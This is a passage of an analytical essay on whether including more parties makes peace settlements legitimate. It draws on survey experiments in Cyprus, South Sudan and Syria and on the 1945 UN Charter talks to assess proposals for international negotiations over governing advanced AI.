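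The 24 experts of 2023 came from both left and right and agreed on a complete draft, but the council rewrote it, and the original never went to a vote. Of the drafts, the experts' text came closest to an agreement among rivals. Voters might have approved it because it offended fewer people, or rejected it because politicians had appointed everyone who wrote it. After the second defeat, Boric said his government would not try again, and the constitution of 1980 stayed in force.

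## Experiments and surveys on what people accept

We can't tell from Chile whether voters would have accepted either draft if other people had written it, because each draft came from only one body. A survey experiment can answer that kind of question. Researchers describe a settlement to several hundred people and change one detail, such as who negotiated it, for a randomly chosen half of them. Random assignment should make the two groups alike in other respects, so if one group accepts the settlement more readily, the detail is probably the reason.

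Experiments remove the selection effect found in comparisons of countries, because the researcher decides whether the talks were open, rather than a leader who already wants peace. They can also test the legitimacy argument directly. But participants usually judge an imaginary settlement, and their answers have no consequences.

### Civil society at the table in Cyprus

For *Inclusiveness and the Perceived Legitimacy of Peace Treaties*, Kanol surveyed 400 Turkish Cypriots in a district of northern Nicosia. Half read that the leaders of the two sides had agreed to reunify the island after three months of intense negotiations, and that both leaders were satisfied. The other half read that 50 "representative civil society organizations from both sides" had also taken an active part, and that most of them were satisfied too.

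Everyone then rated, from 0 to 6, the fairness of the decision, their satisfaction with the outcome and their willingness to accept it. Kanol averaged the three ratings into a legitimacy score. Involving civil society raised the score by 0.01 points, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a small benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely.

The result is more striking because the longer text gave people two reasons to approve of the agreement, that civil society had taken part and that it liked the outcome. But the survey could have missed a real effect. The average score was already 4.7 and answers varied widely, so many people must have given scores at or near the maximum, which left little room for an increase.

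Some respondents may also have answered carelessly, circling the same number down the page. The question straight after the three on legitimacy was about trust in civil society organisations, and the answers matched the legitimacy score almost perfectly. Answers to two later adjacent questions, on trust in Greek Cypriots and on voting in a referendum, matched each other just as closely. Kanol treats this as a technical problem and leaves one question from each pair out of the analysis, but careless answering is a simpler explanation.

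Kanol (2015) had already run the experiment with 337 Greek Cypriot students and also found no effect. This was a separate test, but it used the same design, so any fault in the design would affect both results.

Respondents in northern Nicosia also did not learn which organisations had taken part or whether those organisations had changed anything. Other research that Kanol reviews suggests that influence matters. The political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse found that people were frustrated when they could voice an opinion but nobody took it into account, and that they thought a decision more legitimate when they could influence it. This fits Paffenholz's finding that influence mattered more than the number of participants.

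Cyprus may eventually provide a less hypothetical test. Harris reports in *At Last, Cyprus Offers a Table for Its Citizens* that Cyprus's two leaders have jointly set up a civil society body that is supposed to contribute directly to their negotiations. Harris had campaigned for such a body and is only cautiously excited about it.

### An enemy's endorsement in South Sudan

In an endorsement experiment, all participants judge the same policy, but researchers vary who they say supports it. *If They Endorse It, I Can't Trust It* (Haas and Khadka 2020) used this design in South Sudan in 2016, during a lull in the civil war between forces loyal to President Salva Kiir, a Dinka, and those of Riek Machar, a Nuer. The two leaders had signed a peace agreement in August 2015.

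Interviewers asked people how much they supported six policies from the 2015 peace accords, including power-sharing, a unified army and a new constitution. Some heard only that a policy "has been proposed", while others heard that Kiir's government or Machar's opposition had proposed it. The table shows how much each leader's name changed support, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers spread around the average. Researchers usually call a change of 0.8 large.

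| Respondents | Who had attacked their group | Kiir's name | Machar's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinka | Mainly Machar's side | +0.07 (not significant) | −1.21 |
| Nuer | Mainly Kiir's side | −1.89 | −0.14 (not significant) |
| Shilluk | Kiir's side | −1.34 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| Luo | Both sides | 0.00 (not significant) | +0.08 (not significant) |

On the original five-point scale, Machar's name lowered Dinka support by 0.5 to 1 point, depending on the policy, and Kiir's name lowered Nuer support by 0.6 to 2 points. Neither leader's name raised support among his own ethnic group.

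Haas and Khadka think that people reacted mainly out of fear that the other side would exploit the agreement, rather than hatred of the enemy. They point out that the Luo did not react against either leader, although both sides had attacked them. But the Luo also had reason to fear both sides, so their answers don't clearly favour either explanation. The Shilluk result comes from only 59 people.

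The experiment also did not test the most realistic case, in which both leaders endorse the terms together. A Dinka who hears that Machar proposed a policy may assume that it favours Machar, but this is less likely if Kiir has signed it too. Most people who heard no name supported the policies, and they may have guessed that both sides did too. Haas and Khadka doubt that a joint endorsement would fully offset the effect of naming the enemy leader.

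Still, the experiment suggests a drawback of inclusion that the bargaining examples did not show. Bringing an armed enemy into the talks may be the only way to stop it fighting, but its signature can make the agreement less acceptable to everyone it fought.

Haas and Khadka discuss similar experiments in Colombia, where an endorsement from the FARC guerrillas reduced support for peace policies. An endorsement from former president Álvaro Uribe, who had led the campaign against the peace agreement in the 2016 referendum, increased support among people who liked him. The sitting president's endorsement had no such effect among his own supporters. If the result holds elsewhere, negotiators may gain more public support by winning over a popular sceptic than by adding another ally.

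### Who calls for a ceasefire in Syria

Fabbe, Hazlett and Sınmazdemir (2018), in *A Persuasive Peace*, surveyed 1,120 Syrian refugees in Turkey in the autumn of 2016. About 70 per cent felt closest to the opposition, and almost nobody felt represented by Bashar al-Assad's government. Each refugee heard that somebody had spoken in favour of "laying down arms and returning to a non-violent political process". The speaker was a Syrian army commander, an opposition commander, a civilian, or a civilian who had lost a limb in the war.

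Refugees were 11 percentage points more likely to agree when the speaker was a civilian than when he was a government commander, and 14 points more likely than when he was an opposition commander. Civilians were more persuasive than the opposition commander even among refugees who identified with the opposition. It made no difference whether the civilian had been injured.

This appears to contradict the results from Cyprus, but the experiments changed different things. In Cyprus, civil society joined the leaders, whereas in the Syrian survey a civilian replaced a commander. A real ceasefire needs the commanders' agreement, so mediators can't replace them with civilians. The survey also had no version without a named speaker, so it can't show whether civilians made the ceasefire more attractive or commanders made it less so. Fabbe and colleagues conclude that including civilians in peace processes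 can help to secure broader support, which may be true, but they didn't test whether it matters who negotiates a ceasefire, only who speaks up for it.

Their other experiment varied how the interviewer described the war. Some refugees heard that their community had suffered, and others that its members had fought hard and sacrificed a lot. Those who heard about suffering were 18 points more likely to accept a settlement that left Assad's government with some power, and 24 points more likely in neighbourhoods where people had been killed or injured. The description of the war therefore changed people's answers at least as much as the identity of the person proposing peace. This suggests that even traumatised people can be open to compromise, but also that their survey answers may not be very stable.

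### Terms that both communities accept

The experiments on Cyprus, South Sudan and Syria leave the terms of the settlement fixed or unstated. A conjoint experiment varies many terms at once and asks people to choose between two packages, as the Chilean one did with imaginary constitutions. For Cyprus, one peace package might leave the town of Morphou under Turkish Cypriot control and pay high compensation for lost property, while the other gives the town to the Greek Cypriots and pays little compensation. A computer combines the terms at random, so over thousands of choices each term appears alongside every kind of alternative. If a term makes no difference, people choose packages containing it half the time.

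In *Shaping sustainable peace*, Sudulich, Morgan-Jones and colleagues (2026) used this method in 2019 with 817 Greek Cypriots, 804 Turkish Cypriots and 738 people in Northern Ireland. Each person judged five pairs of packages.

Territory divided people most. Turkish Cypriots chose 58 per cent of the packages in which they kept Morphou, while Greek Cypriots chose 38 per cent of the same packages. In Northern Ireland the dispute was over where to put the customs border after Brexit. Unionists chose 58 per cent of the packages that put it between Northern Ireland and the Irish Republic, and nationalists chose 63 per cent of those that put it between Northern Ireland and Great Britain.

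Compensation for lost property was popular on both sides in Cyprus. Greek Cypriots chose packages with the most generous scheme 58 per cent of the time, and Turkish Cypriots did so 54 per cent of the time. Financial terms had less shared appeal in Northern Ireland, where the question was about public spending. Nationalists preferred a 10 per cent increase and unionists preferred matching the rest of the United Kingdom, though the two groups did not differ significantly over a 5 per cent increase.

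In Cyprus, every combination of guarantors the researchers offered was divisive, although they had expected both communities to accept neutral outsiders. Turkish Cypriots disliked giving other countries a role, especially members of the European Union. Greek Cypriots preferred any of the alternatives to the former guarantors, Britain, Greece and Turkey. Northern Ireland's communities agreed more easily on human rights courts, provided that British, European and international courts were all involved.

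Power-sharing, which takes up much of negotiators' time, hardly affected people's choices. The two communities in Cyprus never differed by more than about 4 points over how to form the executive, and unionists and nationalists in Northern Ireland did not differ significantly either. Sudulich and colleagues suggest that leaders may be freer to compromise on power-sharing than they think. But both places had been largely peaceful for years. People who expect to be attacked, and the parties that have to share government, may care much more about who controls it.

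These percentages don't measure approval, because respondents had to choose one of two packages even if they would vote against both in a referendum. A package can therefore win often without having majority support. The survey still helps to find terms that a mediator could combine. In *Citizens and peace mediations in divided societies* (2022), Loizides, Psaltis and colleagues, who are much the same team, concluded from a conjoint experiment in Cyprus that there are settlements both publics could accept.

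None of the packages specified who had negotiated them, so the experiment can't show how much the process matters compared with the terms. But if the terms matter most, including a group in the negotiations will make a settlement more acceptable to its members mainly when the group gets something they want into the text. Negotiators could also use surveys like this one to learn what a group wants without giving it a seat, although the group would then have nobody at the table to insist on it.

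### Syrians who took part in consultations

The UN envoy Staffan de Mistura set up a Civil Society Support Room in 2016, alongside the Geneva talks between the Syrian government and the opposition. Its members met each other and the UN mediators but had no seat in the negotiations. Between 2018 and 2020, a researcher conducted 41 interviews with Syrian civil society members (most of whom had attended the Room), UN mediators and outside experts.

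The civil society members generally agreed that their presence could make the talks more legitimate, because they knew what people in their communities needed. But invitations often came at short notice and without an agenda. The UN invited different people each time to give more of them a chance to take part, which made it hard to build on earlier discussions. Some organisations refused to attend in December 2017 because they did not think the discussions were serious enough.

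Attending could also damage members' standing at home. Much of what happened in Geneva was confidential, and people who had not been invited became suspicious. Members had to explain to their own networks why they kept going to meetings that seemed to achieve nothing. Others asked whom they represented, although many had never claimed to represent anyone but themselves. The organisers tried to balance people close to the government with people close to the opposition, and some members said they had begun to see one another in those terms.

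These accounts describe what participants thought others felt about them, which is weaker evidence than asking the wider public. The talks were also stalled, mainly because the government did not want to negotiate, and consultations might look better beside talks that were making progress. But the interviews suggest that inclusion may reduce legitimacy when participants have to defend their part in talks that produce no agreement, as the Syrians did. The Cypriot experiments could not detect this effect because Kanol's respondents read about organisations that had helped to produce an agreement and were pleased with it.

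### Legitimacy as an explanation

The results from Cyprus count against the simplest version of the legitimacy argument, that people accept a settlement more readily because they hear that civil society took part. If Nilsson's 64 per cent reduction in risk reflects a real effect of inclusion, public approval of who took part probably doesn't explain much of it.

Including organisations in negotiations could still build legitimacy more slowly. A church that helped to negotiate an agreement can spend months persuading its congregation to support it, and one sentence in a questionnaire doesn't reproduce that. Kanol also notes that taking part might change the organisations' own attitudes, which the experiment did not measure. Both effects would depend on which organisations took part and how many people listened to them.

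The experiments also provide little evidence about the kind of exclusion that did most damage in the case studies. In both of Kanol's versions, the respondents' own leader had negotiated and approved the agreement, whereas Sunni Arabs in Iraq in 2005 had to judge a constitution that other communities' leaders had settled without them. None of the experiments told people that their own community had no delegate, though an experiment could do so. The Cypriot results are therefore not evidence that people don't mind being left out.

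Answers to hypothetical questions may also be a poor guide to how people would vote. The Turkish Cypriots gave the imaginary agreement 4.7 out of 6 for legitimacy, but when Kanol asked how they would vote in a referendum the next day, the average answer was 2.5, slightly closer to no than to yes. They may have had a different agreement in mind when answering the referendum question, but it is easier to call a settlement acceptable than to vote for it. In a real referendum, opponents also have months to explain what people stand to lose, as they did in Chile.

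People also may not say what they think. Fabbe and colleagues note that refugees might have refused a compromise because they worried about informants for the opposition. If so, the civilian speaker seemed persuasive partly because they made refugees feel safer admitting that they wanted peace. That could be useful in real negotiations, even though it doesn't change anyone's mind.

Average opinion is also a poor guide to the views of the people most likely to wreck a settlement. Even if 95 per cent of the public would accept an agreement, the remaining 5 per cent may include enough armed men to restart the war.

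## Proposals for negotiations after transformative AI

In *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion* (Forethought, January 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill sketches a founding negotiation that would take place just as AI begins to transform society. He defines an intelligence explosion as a speed-up in technology, including AI itself, that would be on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution but might take only a few months or years.

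### A one-month convention

A panel of leading experts would decide when the explosion had begun, guided by AI benchmarks, investment figures and economic data. The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month from that point and hold a convention during the pause.

MacAskill wants the threshold to come before any country is far more powerful than all the others. At that point, rivals could still threaten to steal the leading country's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system), withhold essential equipment or even retaliate with nuclear weapons, so it would be risky to leave them out of the talks. But he also wants the threshold to come late enough that politicians can see what is coming and delegates can use AI to help them deliberate.

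Any country that verifiably paused too, and refrained from theft and other aggression, could send delegates. MacAskill names the United States, some European countries and China as the key ones. The delegates would give input on a series of treaties, but he expects the United States would probably still make the decisions, because he doubts anything else is politically feasible.

The agenda would be very large, including limits on further AI development, who owns resources in space, new weapons of mass destruction, how to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police, and the rights of digital beings.

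MacAskill gives several reasons for concentrating all this in one month. A declared threshold turns a gradual change into an event that politicians and campaigners can respond to, and gives think tanks a reason to prepare. The United States would lose little from a short pause if it is well ahead, and delegates could extend the pause if they needed more time. He also suggests that AI researchers could form a union and refuse to keep working past the threshold unless the United States kept its promise.

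He also answers the objection that the leading country would rather continue and take all the power. He argues that a pause would reduce the danger of theft, supply cuts or a pre-emptive attack, and that political leaders might fear an intelligence explosion that could sweep them away too. Another objection is that the treaties would be worthless once the United States was supreme. He replies that it might choose to honour them, or that the delegates could build in enforcement, for example by requiring all further development to take place in an international project. He concedes that the plan works only if the explosion takes months or a few years, and only if the leading country is more than a month ahead.

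The American lead may be long enough. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task).

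Verification looks harder. Scher and colleagues think governments would have to locate existing AI chips and give inspectors physical access to them. Nobody could organise that within a month, so China would have to accept monitoring before it knew what it would get from the convention.

MacAskill considers immediate regulation the most compelling alternative to his plan. He introduces the note as part of a line of research he doesn't currently plan to pursue further, and Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) makes the same remark about most of the related papers.

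### San Francisco, 1945

MacAskill cites the founding of the United Nations as his precedent. He writes that countries could become members partly as a reward for joining the war against the Axis powers, and that the United States wrote almost all of the UN Charter. He thinks the UN came close to meaningful global governance but fell short.

At Yalta in February 1945, Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin decided which countries to invite to the conference that would write the UN Charter. Their protocol (reproduced by CVCE, an online archive of European history) invited the existing members of the wartime alliance called the United Nations, and nine other countries, including Turkey, if they declared war by 1 March. Time reported that seats "sold like hot cakes" and that Turkey was open about its motives.

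MacAskill's condition for sending delegates would work similarly. Most countries have no frontier AI to pause, so they could meet it about as easily as Turkey declared war on a nearly beaten Germany. China might have to give up a great deal to meet it.

The United Nations' *Preparatory Years* lists 47 countries that eventually signed the alliance's declaration. All of them went to San Francisco except Poland, which had fought since the first day of the war but had no generally recognised government. According to the United Nations' *The San Francisco Conference*, the conference admitted four more countries (Argentina, Denmark, and the Soviet republics of Byelorussia and Ukraine), bringing the total to 50.

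Germany, Japan and most colonies had no delegation at the San Francisco Conference. *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (James, 2024) explains that the powers at Yalta had also agreed not to put British and French colonies under UN trusteeship unless Britain and France volunteered them.

The US State Department chose which American civil society groups could attend the conference that drafted the UN Charter, and did not invite isolationists or supporters of world government. Van der Merwe and Hadshar's *Research note on the UN Charter* credits the groups that attended with three modest successes: a mention of education, a commission on human rights, and a formal relationship between the UN and voluntary organisations. The delegates ignored the groups on security, the veto and trusteeship.

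By then the main decisions had already been made elsewhere. An American draft of December 1943 contained the basic structure of the UN, and the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China agreed on a fuller version at Dumbarton Oaks, an estate in Washington, in the autumn of 1944. Van der Merwe and Hadshar, in a note also published by Forethought, qualify MacAskill's claim about authorship. They find that the British did more of the work than American accounts suggest, and let the Americans take the credit so that the US public would support the plan. The other great powers contributed very little.

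A one-month convention would be half as long as the 1945 San Francisco conference on the UN Charter, which took two months even though it started from a draft. MacAskill expects much of the work to happen beforehand, as it often does with constitutions, so the governments and think tanks that prepare the drafts might have more influence than the delegates.

### The great-power veto

The leaders of the four sponsoring powers all wanted a veto in the Security Council. James shows that they disagreed mainly about whether a country could use it in a dispute it was a party to. Stalin insisted it could. At Yalta they agreed that a party to a dispute would have to abstain on proposals for settling it peacefully, but could vote on the use of force. France, which was at first reluctant to take a permanent seat, became the fifth country with a veto.

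Smaller countries objected in San Francisco. Herbert Evatt, who led the opposition for Australia, accepted a veto over military action but not over attempts at conciliation. He reported in a cable of 13 June (*Evatt to Chifley*, 1945) that his amendment had lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. Belgium, Canada and India abstained although they had declared support for Australia's general position. Even if every abstainer had voted with him, he would have had only 25 of 45 votes, short of the two-thirds he needed.

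The two-thirds rule could also have helped the small countries. James reports that the committee approved the veto by 30 votes to 2, again with 15 abstentions. If the abstainers had voted against it, the veto would have had 30 of 47 votes, just short of two-thirds.

The small countries apparently had enough votes to stop the veto but chose not to use them. US Senator Tom Connally had torn up a copy of the draft in front of the delegates and told them they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but also that they had torn up the Charter. In an earlier cable, Evatt had predicted that most countries would yield under great pressure and hope for improvement later.

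They did keep one concession. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, wanted the veto to cover even the discussion of a dispute, and Stalin dropped this demand in June at the request of an American envoy. James thinks Stalin may have compromised because he was getting his way in Poland. The United States had refused to accept Molotov's demand, so this is probably better evidence of American influence than of the small countries' influence.

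### Who would decide about AI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), also by MacAskill, is about building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. He models the project on Intelsat, an international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, Intelsat gave its member states votes based on how much they used the system.

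*Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) considers whether the first project to build AGI could become so powerful that it is in effect a world government. Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence, perhaps for decades, so the agreement they propose would restrict AI development instead of sharing control of it.

| Proposal | First members | Who decides | Countries outside |
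|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's convention | Countries that verifiably pause | Probably the United States | Send no delegates |
| Intelsat for AGI | United States and eight allies | United States on most matters, two-thirds of votes on major ones | Get benefits if they stop frontier training, otherwise lose AI-related trade |
| MacAskill and Hadshar | A coalition of democracies | Members with fixed, weighted votes | Get major benefits and assurances about their sovereignty |
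| Scher and colleagues | United States and China | An executive council that starts with these two | Face export controls, and sanctions or worse if they pursue superintelligence |

The Intelsat plan's founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan to make it easier for China to join later. He calls the group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but thinks it may be the only feasible way to stop one country deciding everything.

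Votes would be proportional to shares in the project. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would be reserved for countries in good standing, and the remaining 23 per cent would be for sale to later members. The United States could therefore decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

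That second condition is important because the United States could have a two-thirds majority on its own. Before anyone bought the 23 per cent, it would hold 52 of the 77 per cent already allocated, or 67.5 per cent, which would be enough if unsold shares didn't count. The United States would also have this majority if companies bought all the remaining shares, because companies would get no votes. Only the founders' consent would then restrain it, and MacAskill's draft treaty omits that requirement. This is probably an oversight in a rough draft.

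MacAskill and Hadshar prefer a coalition because they think it is less likely to turn into a dictatorship. In their simplified model, each democratic leader has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to rule autocratically. If four leaders had to conspire to take power, the chance that all four would want to is 0.16 per cent. This assumes that each leader's wishes are independent of the others', but allied leaders may face the same temptations at the same time. It also assumes that several countries have to agree, which would not be true of most decisions under the Intelsat plan.

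They see much less to gain from including every country. Moving from one ruler to a coalition that represents hundreds of millions of people multiplies the number represented by more than a hundred million, while expanding from there to all eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. In absolute numbers, however, the second step would add about seven billion people. Their stronger argument is that Washington would probably refuse a global democracy, and that pressing for one could lead it to act alone.

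Scher and colleagues put China on the deciding body from the start, because they think no halt can work without both the United States and China. They would let a small number of countries change the agreement, so that it could adapt quickly, but would try to bring in as many members as possible. Most governments would therefore have to obey restrictions that two others had written. These restrictions would be severe, since the draft bans training runs above a level that several near-frontier models had already passed by 2025.

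### Talks in 2026

Current talks are much less ambitious. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The participants are the two governments, and the next exchange is due by November.

On 29 September President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, according to NDTV Profit's report, *'Robust Internal Control'*.

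The UN process is open to many more countries. A General Assembly resolution of August 2025 created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for all member states, in which companies, researchers and civil society can also take part. It also created a scientific panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. The Associated Press reported that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also briefed the Security Council in September 2026.

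None of these is a founding negotiation. But the governments and companies with the most control over AI hold their own small meetings, while most other countries depend on a forum that cannot make binding decisions.

### How far 1945 is a guide

The United States needed the Soviet Union and Britain to create the UN in 1945, and James concludes that there would have been no UN without vetoes for all three. After an intelligence explosion, the leader in AI might not need any other country's cooperation. MacAskill and Hadshar imagine a project that could automate almost the whole economy, build an army very quickly and disarm every other country without bloodshed. In that case, the risk that outsiders would wreck a deal would be close to zero, so almost no concessions would be worth making to include them.

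If one country became dominant, the others might be in a position more like that of the small countries in 1945 than that of the great powers. The small countries had delegates, speeches and enough votes to block the veto, but they needed the UN more than the great powers needed them. MacAskill hopes that ideology and abundance would make a dominant country generous, since it could share by giving up only a small part of an enormous gain. He may be right, but the other countries would be relying on its goodwill.

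Perhaps no country will become so dominant. The United States tested the first atomic bomb three weeks after delegates signed the Charter. In 1946, when it was still the only country with the bomb, it proposed international control of atomic weapons, but the Soviet Union blocked the plan. Superintelligence might give its owner a more complete advantage than a few bombs did. MacAskill and Hadshar admit that nobody knows how fast, sustained or concentrated an intelligence explosion would be.

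Holding the talks early helps only if the promises last. The Intelsat plan would give every founder's leaders switches that could shut down the project's data centres, and would divide the encrypted model weights among the founders. These measures would be a better guarantee than a signed agreement alone, because weaker members could stop the project if the United States broke its promises. They would presumably stop working as a guarantee if the United States could secretly copy the weights or train a new system outside the project.

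Some of those affected could not attend at all. MacAskill and Hadshar point out that most beings whose interests matter morally are future people, animals or digital minds, and that neither a coalition nor a global democracy would represent them. The slaves and women excluded from the Philadelphia convention could have spoken for themselves, but an animal or a person not yet born would need a representative and could not choose or dismiss one.

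Digital minds, if they come to exist, might be able to attend negotiations themselves. But if each had a vote, whoever could copy them fastest could win every election. MacAskill and Hadshar therefore want each country's voting power fixed in advance, though they acknowledge that it could become very disproportionate as populations change.

The proposals address most of these difficulties by making the first arrangement temporary. The Intelsat draft requires permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner. A temporary arrangement could help future people more than a token delegate would, since some of them would be alive for the second negotiation.

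Americans who stayed away from the Philadelphia convention got a Bill of Rights within a few years, but the UN Charter has been harder to change. Amendments need approval from two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Van der Merwe and Hadshar count only five amendments, all made to accommodate a larger membership. A conference to review the Charter was due in 1955 but never took place. The Global Governance Forum's *Reinventing the United Nations* argues that a review is still possible, but the countries that gained most in 1945 can block any change to their position.

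The Intelsat draft could have the same problem. Amendments would need two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could block them with its 52 per cent. The draft sets a deadline for permanent terms but doesn't specify what happens if the members miss it. If the old terms continued, the United States could keep its majority by refusing to agree. A rule that ended its majority at the deadline would give it a reason to negotiate, provided the other members could still enforce the rule.
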